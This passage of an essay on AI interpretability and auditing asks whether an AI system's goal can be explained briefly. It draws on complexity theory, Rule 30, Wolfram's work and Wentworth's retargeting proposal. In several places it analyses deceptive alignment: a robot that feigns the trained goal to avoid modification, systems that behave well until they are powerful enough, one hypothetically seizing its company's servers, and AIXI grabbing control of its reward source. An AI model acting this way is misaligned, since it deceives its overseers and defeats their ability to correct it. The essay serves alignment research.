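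To see where their inequality comes from, imagine sending $y$ to someone who already has $x$. You first send them a faithful explanation of the system, which takes $\ell$ bits. They can now calculate the system's probabilities, so you can use a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for $y$ takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The two parts together describe $y$ to someone who has $x$, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such description. Averaging over the environment gives

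$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)] + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) + c \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[K(Y \mid X)].$$

The logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. If the outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because one can always describe an output by writing it out, so $K(y \mid x)$ can't be much more than the length of $y$. A one-page answer of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, and an auditor can easily read one page. Suzuki and Wang point out that even a small model with 7 billion parameters takes 56 billion bits to write out at 8 bits each. That is more than two million times the most that the inequality could require for that answer.

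There is also a limit that comes from randomness. The entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the input and the environment's exact probabilities $P$. No system can have an average log-perplexity below it. A standard theorem, which appears in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), limits how far expected complexity can exceed entropy. If the environment is computable, then up to a constant

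$$\mathbb{E}[K(Y \mid X)] \le H(Y \mid X) + K(P).$$

The argument about sending $y$ also proves this, if the description you send is of the environment rather than the system. Let $D$ be the amount by which the system's average log-perplexity exceeds the entropy. Combining the two inequalities shows that Suzuki and Wang's result can require at most about $K(P) - D$ bits of explanation, which is very few if a short rule governs the environment.

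Suppose the environment returns 1,000 fair coin tosses for every input. The expected complexity of its outputs is about 1,000 bits, so the environment is fairly complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. The best possible system assigns every sequence the same probability. One line explains that system perfectly, and its log-perplexity of 1,000 bits is enough on its own to satisfy the inequality.

Suzuki and Wang anticipate the worry that entropy might account for all the complexity. In their counterexample, the environment always produces the same incompressible string. The entropy is zero because the output is certain, but the string's complexity can be arbitrarily large. A system that always predicts the string correctly must contain it, and so must any faithful explanation. The inequality can therefore require an explanation of some length, but both limits still apply. The required explanation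 is still no longer than one output, and, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes about the same kind of example, the environment's own description must also contain the string.

A better defense is to apply the inequality to many outputs at once. Suppose a system correctly answers a million unrelated questions, and each answer contains 100 bits that nobody could work out from the question or the other answers. If we treat the answers as a single output, its complexity is about 100 million bits and its entropy is zero. A faithful explanation of the system therefore needs about 100 million bits, or roughly 4,000 pages. A complete account of a knowledgeable system has to be long even though each answer is short, but almost all of that length is facts about the world.

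A system can perform almost as well as possible without matching the full complexity of its environment. Suzuki and Wang themselves construct environments in which a system with a short explanation comes as close as one likes to the best possible score, although the environment's exact rule is far longer than the explanation. They build these environments by very slightly changing the system's simple probabilities at an output that takes many bits to specify. They use this construction to show that $K(P)$ is a poor measure of how hard an environment is.

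The inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave less faithful ones to future work. They advise explaining the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) uses a different argument to reach the stronger conclusion that no set of rules can capture what makes language models valuable. If people could fully explain a language model, Cheng argues, they could write its behavior down as readable rules. Those rules would amount to an expert system, but expert systems are much weaker than language models. Engineers built such systems in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules.

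The history shows that people failed to write good enough rules by hand, not that no such rules exist. A language model's code and weights are a set of exact rules with all of the model's abilities. An engineer can read any one line, but there are far too many to read them all. Cheng replies to this kind of point that the problem is structure, not quantity. In a skill such as a master butcher's, the best wrist angle depends on the force, the force depends on the gap between the bones, and everything varies continuously, which separate if-then rules cannot capture. But language models run on digital computers, which do arithmetic in discrete steps on numbers of limited precision, so this argument does not apply to them even if it holds for a butcher's skill.

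The argument still supports a narrower claim, that rules short enough to collect by interview will probably miss much of what a capable system can do. Cheng thinks studying a model's internals can nevertheless reduce the most dangerous blind spots. The paper also cites an argument from Stephen Wolfram, independent of the history of expert systems, that some computations have no shortcut.

### Finding an explanation that exists

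Even if a short and faithful explanation exists, finding it may take too long. A logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the letters makes it true. Nobody knows a method that decides this quickly for every formula, and one exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

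One can turn any such formula into a small neural network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network always outputs 0, and its smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of its parts that reproduces its output on every input, is that constant. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable, so such a method can exist only if P = NP.

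The same construction works for explanations of a single decision. One natural kind of explanation is the smallest set of input features that guarantees the network's answer, whatever the other features are. For an input on which the network outputs 0, this set is empty if the formula is unsatisfiable, because the network then outputs 0 on every input. Otherwise, the set contains at least one feature. Even checking a proposed set can be hard, because it requires ruling out every counterexample.

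These results still hold. Other arguments went further, concluding that finding certain explanations must take exponential time. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time to decide whether a formula with three terms per clause can be satisfied grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports that its algorithm takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ steps for $n$ variables. The arguments that assumed the hypothesis therefore fail, although their conclusions could still be true for other reasons. Large problems are still hard, because for a million variables, ignoring constants, the algorithm only reduces the exponent from a million to about 270,000, which still means far more steps than any computer could run.

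All these results are about the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every network, whether a person or a superhuman AI does the search. The results do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Developers might also be able to train systems in ways that avoid the hard cases, much as programmers can write software so that it is easier to prove secure.

### The whole system and its goal

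Legg's theorem is about the complexity of an entire predictor, and the results of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang are about explanations of a system's entire behavior. An auditor is asking only about the system's goal, which may be a small part of what produces that behavior. The system's complexity limits how long a description of the goal can be, but that description could still be very short.

The system that knows a million facts could have two versions, one that tries to give the true answer to every question and one that tries to give the false answer people are most likely to believe. A complete account of either would run to thousands of pages, and most of those pages would be the same, since the second version also has to know the true answers to reliably avoid them. The auditor needs to find the few lines that differ. The theorems do not imply that those lines must be long, but they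 also don't help the auditor find them.

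## The view that some computations have no shortcut

Finding the few lines that specify a system's goal would be of limited use if nobody could work out what they lead to. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method finds its outcome substantially faster than running it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has studied simple programs since the early 1980s, thinks such processes are everywhere and that trained neural networks use them. If he is right, an auditor with a complete and correct description of a system might still have to run it to learn what it will do.

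### Rule 30

Wolfram's standard example is Rule 30, a *cellular automaton*, which is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. Each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its color depends on the three nearest cells in the row above:

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the cells directly above and above to the right are both white, the new cell copies the one above to the left. Otherwise it takes the opposite color. The bottom line of the table, read as a binary number, is 30. Starting from one black cell, the first six rows are:

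```
         1
        111
       11001
      1101111
     110010001
    11011110111
```

Further down, the left side settles into stripes, but the column down the middle, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, looks like a series of coin tosses. Its first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones and never start to repeat, as Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*. He offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions: whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether it is half black in the long run, and whether finding its $n$th cell takes at least about $n$ steps of computation. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about these problems. The most recent progress is a modest result in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026), which proves that the column can't end up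 all one color.

Running the rule as far as the $n$th cell takes roughly $n^2$ cell updates. For the trillionth cell, that is $10^{24}$ updates, or about 32 years on a computer that does $10^{15}$ a second. Rule 90 has a shortcut. It makes a new cell black if exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right is black, which produces a fractal. Natal and Al-saadi (2024) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that one can find any cell in row $n$ of this pattern in about $\log n$ steps, or about 40 steps for row one trillion.

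Natal and Al-saadi also found a slightly faster method for Rule 30. It jumps several rows at once by looking up blocks of cells in a table of every possible block, which cuts the work to about $n^2/\log n$. The table grows very quickly with the size of the jump. By their estimate, one version would need 4.5 petabytes of memory and would overtake well-optimized ordinary code only after about 60 years.

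Parts of the pattern have shortcuts. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) shows that the colors along each diagonal parallel to the right edge repeat in a cycle whose length is a power of two. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas that quickly produce any cell on a chosen diagonal. But written out term by term, the formula for the 20th diagonal has 105 terms and the one for the 44th has 64,939, and each cell further down the center column lies on a deeper diagonal. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, points out that the shortness of a formula does not limit how much work it takes to find.

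Rule 30's irreducibility is therefore a conjecture. Nobody has found a much faster method or proved that none exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also holds that there is no shortcut, was widely believed until an AI system found one.

### Short but hard to foresee

An irreducible process can have a very short description. A program of a few lines prints the first billion cells of Rule 30's center column, so their Kolmogorov complexity is very low. A record of a billion real coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, but anyone who has it can look up toss number 500 million immediately.

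A goal that depends on an irreducible process would have a short description but consequences that are hard to foresee, like the goal that depended on Fermat's last theorem. Suppose the auditor's printout reads "obey the owners unless the trillionth cell of Rule 30's center column is black". The auditor would need about 32 years of computing to learn whether the system is obedient. But the system would need just as long to compute whether to obey.

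Irreducibility limits AI systems as well as the people checking them. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes training a network of about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how one automaton develops. On new patterns, the network usually continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right.

An auditor can learn a network's answer to any one question by running it once. It is harder to check claims about every question it might face, or about what happens after it has acted for a year in a world that responds to it. Running the system for that year to see what it does may mean releasing it.

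### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied these ideas to training. He replaced the neural network with what he calls a rule array, which is simple enough to draw. It is a grid of cells like Rule 30's, except that each position has its own choice between two rules. These choices play the role of a network's weights. In many of his examples, the two rules are AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

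To train an array, Wolfram changes the rule at one random position and runs the array again. He keeps the change unless it takes the result further from the target. One target was a pattern that dies out after exactly 30 steps. One successful run took 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Training another array to compute a simple step function took 50,000 attempted changes. The position of a black cell in the top row represented the input, and its position in the bottom row represented the output. He also trained arrays to compute functions of three binary inputs, such as the rule table for Rule 30.

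Different random changes led to different arrays, and most looked like a jumble. For one task, making a pattern last exactly 50 steps, a person can build a simple solution by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place, but training normally didn't produce it. Wolfram also built an array for Rule 30's table by ordinary engineering. He could follow how it worked, but it was considerably larger than the trained ones.

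Wolfram concludes that training searches the enormous variety of things that simple programs do and keeps whatever happens to fit, rather than building mechanisms. He compares the result to a wall made of stones that were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there. He expects the behavior that training finds to be mostly irreducible, so he doesn't expect a general account of how a trained network works. He also thinks that machine learning would probably not have had its successes if it had been restricted to understandable systems.

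The experiments show that very simple systems can learn by trial and error, that one problem can have many different solutions, and that training can miss a tidy one, but not that the solutions are irreducible. Wolfram infers irreducibility from how complicated the pictures look and from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that our attempts to predict a system's behavior are computations no more sophisticated than the behavior itself. If so, we can't expect to find a systematic way to predict the behavior in fewer steps than the system itself takes.

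Random-looking output is weak evidence that a computation has no shortcut. If the first row of Rule 90 is random, every later row looks random too. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if and only if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the first row. Someone who saw only the picture would have no reason to suspect this.

The result also depends on the training method. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, he got an orderly, "mechanical" route to the target lifetime. The same method got stuck on the step function. Developers train real networks with a continuous version of this method on far larger problems, and we can't tell from the rule arrays whether those networks end up as a jumble.

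Even a jumbled array can behave simply. An array that computes Rule 30's table has only eight possible inputs, so eight bits record its output for every input. A person might never see why those ANDs and XORs produce that table, but the table would still be a completely faithful explanation of the array's behavior. An auditor wouldn't need to understand the mechanism if the behavior had a simple pattern and they could find it.

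### The Collatz argument

Another argument for pessimism starts from a simple procedure. It halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 before coming down to 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number reaches 1.

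The Collatz conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has found no exception (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). In July 2026 two computer proof checkers accepted a disproof that turned out to exploit a bug. In September ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics together, published a proof that some fixed fraction of starting numbers $n$ reach 1 within $10.46 \ln n$ steps. In early December theHigherGeometer (2026) still suggested the conjecture as perhaps the hardest open problem that is easy to explain.

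If mathematicians have failed for this long to settle a question about two lines of arithmetic, it seems optimistic to expect proofs about hundreds of billions of numbers produced by a training run. Similarly, software engineers can often prove that a program is secure if someone wrote it in a suitable language with that proof in mind, but have a much harder time with an arbitrary program from the internet. On this argument, building an AI system by any method that works and trying to secure it afterwards would be hopeless, so developers should restrict their methods in advance to keep Collatz-like questions from coming up.

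A small restriction can make a program much easier to verify. Suppose a program repeats the Collatz step until it reaches 1. Proving that it always finishes means proving the Collatz conjecture, which no one has done. If the programmer adds a counter that stops the program after 10,000 steps, the proof takes one line, and the program will still give the same result for almost any number that people enter. But the programmer can do this only because they know where the loop is and what it is for, and developers usually don't know either of these things about a trained network.

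The argument also depends on restricted methods producing systems as capable as those built with unrestricted methods. The record so far is discouraging, since the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s never caught up with trained networks. And a problem that human mathematicians can't solve may still have a proof. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the paper runs to 60,000 pages and that the computer-checked version has millions of lines. An auditor might one day have to rely on a proof like that about an AI system without being able to follow it.

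### Predicting at a coarser level

Irreducibility rules out shortcuts to the exact outcome, but people often want something less exact. Nobody can predict the color of a distant cell in Rule 30's center column without doing the long computation, but about half of the next million cells will probably be black. Wolfram calls predictable features like this *pockets of reducibility*. He holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many of them, and thinks science mostly consists of finding them. For instance, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

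Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for pockets in cellular automata by *coarse-graining*. They divided the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell according to a fixed table, and looked for a rule that the new cells obey. They required an exact match, meaning that running the automaton and then summarizing it gives the same result as summarizing it first and then running the new rule. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 automata of Rule 30's type, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, though a search with larger blocks might still succeed.

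However, an exact summary can be nearly useless. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, mentions that Rule 110 can turn into Rule 0, under which every cell becomes white and stays white. One way to get this result is to divide Rule 110's cells into blocks of five and call a block black only if it reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so every block is white after the first row. This prediction is always correct, but it tells us almost nothing about Rule 110, which can run any program. Wolfram likewise cautions that pockets of reducibility in trained networks may have little to do with anything we care about.

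Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, argues that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only by the highest standards, such as requiring exact answers, answers for every possible case, or answers arbitrarily far into the future. No science meets those standards. Finding the shortest route through 100 towns may be infeasible, but approximate methods quickly find good routes. Forecasters grade predictions by degrees of accuracy. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities in each forecast and what happened, then averages these sums over all the forecasts. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for the worst possible one.

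This seems right about prediction in general, but a forecaster can have a good average score and still miss the one case that matters to an auditor. Suppose a system behaves well on 99,999 days and takes over its company's servers on the next. A forecaster who was certain every day that it would behave well gets a Brier score of 0.00002, which is almost perfect. So an AI system whose computation is irreducible can still be predictable in some useful ways, but the facts that bear on safety may not be among the predictable ones.

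### Predicting that a chess engine wins

Chess shows how large the gap between the two kinds of prediction can be. Suppose an observer guesses a strong engine's next move correctly half the time. Over a game in which the engine makes 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. Predicting the result is much easier. In the Elo rating system, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

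$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 1,000 points, the expected score is 0.997.

The observer can predict that the engine will win because the engine changes its plan when the opponent plays something unexpected, and still wins. A stronger engine is more certain to win, even though its moves are harder to guess. In Rule 30, by contrast, changing one cell changes more and more of the pattern below it. In this respect, systems that steer toward a goal are easier to predict than systems that don't.

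But the observer knows that the engine is trying to win, while the auditor still has to find out what the AI system is trying to do. Until then, the auditor can't use the prediction that the system will succeed to work out what it will bring about. The rules of chess also limit how the engine can win. Outside a game, a system could pursue a harmless goal by harmful means, and an auditor who predicted only that it would succeed would miss the harm.

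### When a goal is a large-scale regularity

Someone who had never heard of chess could discover the engine's goal by watching it play, because games that began in very different ways would keep ending with the opponent's king trapped. An observer can discover a goal this way when many different starting points and disturbances lead to the same sort of outcome, and the observer has a concept for that outcome. "Move right" in CoinRun meets both conditions, and researchers found it by moving the coin and seeing that the agent still went right.

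If a system maximizes quantity 417, its actions may converge just as reliably, but on an outcome the auditor has no word for. If it has 10,000 competing drives, the ones that determine its actions may depend on small details of each situation, in which case there is no single kind of outcome for the auditor to recognize.

A goal can also refer to an irreducible process. "Do what people would endorse after a thousand years of careful reflection" is easy to read and might be a good goal. But if the reflection has no shortcut, neither the auditor nor the system can know exactly what people would endorse. At best, they could predict some broad features, such as that people would still object to being killed.

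A regularity can also hold for a very long time and then fail. Wolfram's essay on the Rule 30 prizes mentions a formula, the logarithmic integral, that estimates how many prime numbers there are below $n$. The estimate is too high in every case computed so far, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some $n$ below $10^{317}$, which ordinary testing would not have revealed. An AI system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise would have a similarly unbroken record. To tell it apart from a system that will go on behaving well, an auditor would need to know how it represents its goal.

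## The view that a goal can be a short pointer into a world model

A system that predicts people well must represent a great deal about what they want, because what people want affects what they do. That knowledge may take up gigabytes, but the system needs it for prediction whatever its own goal is. To make the system pursue what people want, one only has to specify which part of its world model defines its goal. Such a short specification is a *pointer*, and whatever it picks out is its *referent*. The relevant length is $K(g \mid w)$, which can be tiny even if Yudkowsky is right about $K(g)$.

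For a realistic idea of how tiny, consider the work of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained a second network to break down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's language models, into *features*. Each feature is a direction in that activity, and on average fewer than 300 are active on any one word piece. Some respond to recognizable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code or deception. The largest set had 33,554,432 features, so the number of bits needed to pick one out is

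$$\log_2 33{,}554{,}432 = 25.$$

About 65% of these features never became active in a sample of 10 million word pieces. Dropping them would save another 1.5 bits.

The 25 bits don't include anything it took to learn the features. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, but suppose each direction consists of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each. Writing out one direction would then take 160,000 bits, and all of them about 670 gigabytes. Those numbers couldn't be interpreted without the rest of the network. None of this counts toward $K(g \mid w)$, just as the encyclopedia doesn't count when the reader has the same edition, but the auditor doesn't have the system's world model.

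A goal may also need more than one concept. A list of 100 features with a 16-bit weight for each takes 4,100 bits, about half of Yudkowsky's illustrative 1,000 bytes. A description of a real goal could still fit on a few pages, though it would have to specify how the concepts combine, since "keep promises that people made freely" is more than a weighted sum of promises, people and freedom.

A short pointer should in principle be easy to train, because 25 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one feature if each answer rules out half of those remaining. Wentworth makes a similar argument in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). If networks end up with roughly human concepts of what people want, it shouldn't take many "bits-of-optimization" to make them pursue it. But he gives ordinary training on human feedback only about a 10% chance of working, because the people who rate a system's answers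 make systematic errors. The world model also contains the concept "what raters will approve of", which takes about as many bits to pick out as "what is good for people". Because it predicts the ratings better, more ratings with the same errors would only strengthen the wrong pointer.

### AIXI

The cleanest example of a readable goal attached to an unreadable world model is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$, then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. If its last step is $m$, it chooses

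$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,(r_t + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The final sum runs over every program $q$ that would produce this history of observations and rewards in response to these actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. These programs are AIXI's world model, and the alternating maxima and sums are its planning. The goal is the part in brackets, which adds up the rewards.

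After years of experience, the programs that still fit the data might be billions of bits long, and nobody could read them, but the bracket would be no harder to read than at the start. If someone replaced the bracket with a different function of the observations, AIXI would use the same world model to pursue that instead.

AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Its goal is readable only because it concerns a number that arrives from outside, and an agent with that goal has a reason to seize control of whatever sends the number. Suppose its designers wanted it to keep a particular tree healthy. They would have to find the tree in its world model, but that model is an infinite collection of programs, each of which may represent the tree differently or not at all. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. People want the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. Yet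 "the tree" is a concept in their own world models, and there is no general method for matching such concepts to things in the world.

### Goals stored in full and goals stored by reference

Evan Hubinger and colleagues apply the same distinction to trained systems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a system that searches for actions that score well on its own objective. They expect that, after enough varied training, such a system will somewhere contain a full representation of what training rewards. This representation may become the system's own objective, stored in full, which they call internalization. It may instead be part of the system's world model, with the objective pointing to it, which they call corrigible alignment.

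A system can also represent the intended goal in its world model while its objective points to something else. One example is a robot on a grid of nine squares whose trainers reward it for reaching corner A, but whose goal is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and its trainers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B immediately, they will change its goal, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three runs. A robot that does this behaves perfectly in training, and it needs as good a model of the intended goal as a robot that actually has that goal.

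Storing a goal as a pointer takes fewer bits than storing it in full, because the system can look up the details as it runs. Suppose the intended goal takes a million bits in full and a pointer takes 25. A training process that favors short descriptions would then favor a pointer over internalization (storing the goal in full), as Hubinger and colleagues argue. But a pointer to the wrong thing is just as short. A preference for fast computation would favor internalization instead, since looking up the details takes time.

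A short pointer does leave fewer rival goals to rule out. If we assume that training finds shorter goals more easily, a goal of $n$ bits has about $2^n$ rivals that are easier to find, and for each one training needs some situation in which pursuing it scores worse. A 25-bit goal has about 34 million such rivals, while a 1,000-byte goal has about $2^{8000}$.

A pointer also requires a world model that contains the concept it points to. Early humans saw nothing that would have let them infer the existence of DNA, so caring directly about spreading their genes would have required an inborn model of it. Drives about food and pain have much shorter descriptions because they relate directly to the senses. An AI system can learn about its training from what it reads, so it is better placed than early humans were to form the concept its goal would point to. However, the pointer can form only after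 the concept does, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that by then a system with some other lasting goal may already have a reason to deceive its trainers.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposes that developers set the pointer themselves. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumes that they have excellent tools for reading a network's internals, that the network has a concept of something worth aiming at, and that it has a general-purpose search process, which can look for plans to achieve whatever goal it receives. The developers would then:

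1. find the internal concept that corresponds to their chosen target, such as what the user intends;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search process so that it takes this concept as its goal.

In the simplest case, the search reads its goal from a single location. If that location contains the number 417 and "what the user intends" is feature 20,051,377, the developers replace 417 with 20,051,377. The learned goal would then match the one they chose, because they wrote it themselves. An auditor would still have to check that the new number picks out the right concept and that nothing else in the system steers its behavior, but would not have to decipher a goal produced by training.

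Wentworth expects the real procedure to be messier. The target would probably be a statement in the network's internal language rather than a single concept. Developers would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search was still forming, to keep a badly aimed system from emerging first. He also doesn't think the method is robust enough to use on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

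### Natural abstractions

The first step works only if the network has a concept close enough to ours. Wentworth expects this because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind will form roughly the same concepts if they learn from the same environment. His standard example is a gas. A liter of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so an exact description of their positions and velocities takes about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ numbers. Collisions multiply any uncertainty about those numbers so quickly that soon only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules help predict what the gas will do. This is true for both a superintelligence and a person, so both have reason to use the same three concepts.

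Wentworth and his collaborators have tried to make this precise with *natural latents*. Take two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a summary $\Lambda$. The summary is a natural latent if, at least approximately,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The first condition means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and the second means that either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 8,000 times. Either half of the tosses reveals the bias fairly accurately, and once you know the bias, one half gives no further information about the other. Two observers who each saw a different half would therefore arrive at the same summary.

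This is a long way from finding "what the user intends" in a network. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth reports that the plan has hardly changed. He calls natural latents a major foothold, but says he is now looking for the next one and doesn't know what it will look like. Natural latents help identify which information matters in the environment, but they help much less with how a mind should represent it. The first step of retargeting depends on how trained networks actually represent that information, a question he calls "much more wide open".

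The figure of 25 bits also depends on the choice of unit. Wentworth complains that researchers pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in a network's activity, and then assume that the network stores concepts in that unit. Even a simple thing can need a huge description in the wrong units. The features that Templeton and colleagues found are directions of this kind, and reconstructions from those features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity at one layer. The concept a goal points to could be in the remainder, or spread over thousands of features, and the pointer would then be longer.

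### Whether there is a search to retarget

Rohin Shah's main objection is that the plan assumes a separable search process, which he thinks the systems that matter probably won't have. Search takes a lot of compute, and a system that can do only $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good candidates.

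If one plan in $10^{100}$ is good enough, finding it takes about 332 bits of selection. Picking the best of a million candidates supplies about 20 of those bits, so the other 312 must come from whatever proposed the candidates. If training shaped the proposals around one goal, and the goal slot were then changed to hold another, the new goal would only choose among plans made for the old one. An auditor who read the goal slot correctly would therefore learn little about what steers the system.

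Wentworth replied that good search methods generate their own shortcuts, many of which don't depend on the goal. In a maze, for example, one can use the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, to guide the search for any exit. He also gave the example of a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Something in that colleague's head, he argued, could evidently take on new goals. Shah accepted that a network might have a search process that sets its own subgoals, with developers changing only the outermost goal. But he expected real systems to be more specialized, with search in a minor role.

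A commenter on Wentworth's update distinguishes a task from a lasting goal. If a person were edited to spend 50 years alone on an island working on one problem in algebraic number theory, the commenter argues, they would eventually ask themselves why they were doing it. Removing their ability to ask would also damage their mathematics, which depends on judging which questions are worth pursuing. Another commenter answers that people can readily make plans for goals they don't have, and that these plans aren't much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. This seems right for an afternoon's work, and the first commenter more or less grants it. But it is much weaker evidence about the goal the auditor cares about, which decides what tasks a system takes on over many years. Experiments on trained networks would be better evidence than analogies with people about whether such a goal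 is stored in one place.

Shah also objects that the plan needs very good interpretability and gets no benefit from a weaker kind. Developers who have located only half of a search process can't retarget just that half. He contrasts this with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the debaters can only show which neurons are active, one can still point out that the other appears to be thinking about making pathogens.

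### Targets that might be short

Even if retargeting works, somebody still has to choose the target. Wentworth guesses that "human values" will be harder to express in a network's internal language than "what the user intends". Three kinds of target are popular partly because they seem simpler than human values. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to reduce waiting times.

A *corrigible* system lets the hospital's staff correct it, change its goal or shut it down, and doesn't work around them. Yudkowsky has suggested that this behavior may have a compact central principle, which would be the same if aliens were building the system or if one AI were building another, and so would contain none of the details of what humans value. Wentworth adds that a mathematically simple target would make it much easier to check that developers had found the right concept in the network. But MIRI's early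 attempts to write the principle down failed, and its simplicity remains unproven.

A system that *follows instructions* has to identify who is giving them and what that person means. It doesn't need a list of everything patients care about in advance, because the details come with each request. But many are unspoken. The system has to know, without being told, that the hospital doesn't want to shorten waits by turning away the sickest patients. So "what they mean" is a short description of the goal only for a reader who understands people very well.

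*Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving a system a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. In Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, the system does what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A procedure can be far shorter than its result. In the hospital, the system might conclude that people would, on reflection, prefer longer waits and more careful treatment. But the procedure has to specify whose reflection counts, under what conditions, and what to do if people still disagree. Each of these choices adds length and could change the answer.

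All three fall outside Yudkowsky's thesis, but the complexity hasn't gone away, since the system has to get it from people when it acts.

### Pointers written in words

AI companies already publish something like this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The January 2026 version has 84 pages and 23,000 words, up from 2,700 words in 2023, according to Computerworld's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets a new constitution embedding safety and ethics*. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word pieces a language model reads. An auditor could read it in about an hour and a half.

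At six characters a word, the document is about 1.1 million bits long. That is far more than 25 bits, but far less than its reader has to know to understand it. Even a small language model of 8 gigabytes is about 60,000 times as long. Anthropic relies on this knowledge. It says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Claude learned from human text, so it expects Claude's reasoning "to draw on human concepts by default". The document has grown since 2023, which suggests that a brief pointer left more to those concepts than the company wanted. Computerworld describes a shift from checklists toward explaining why the principles matter.

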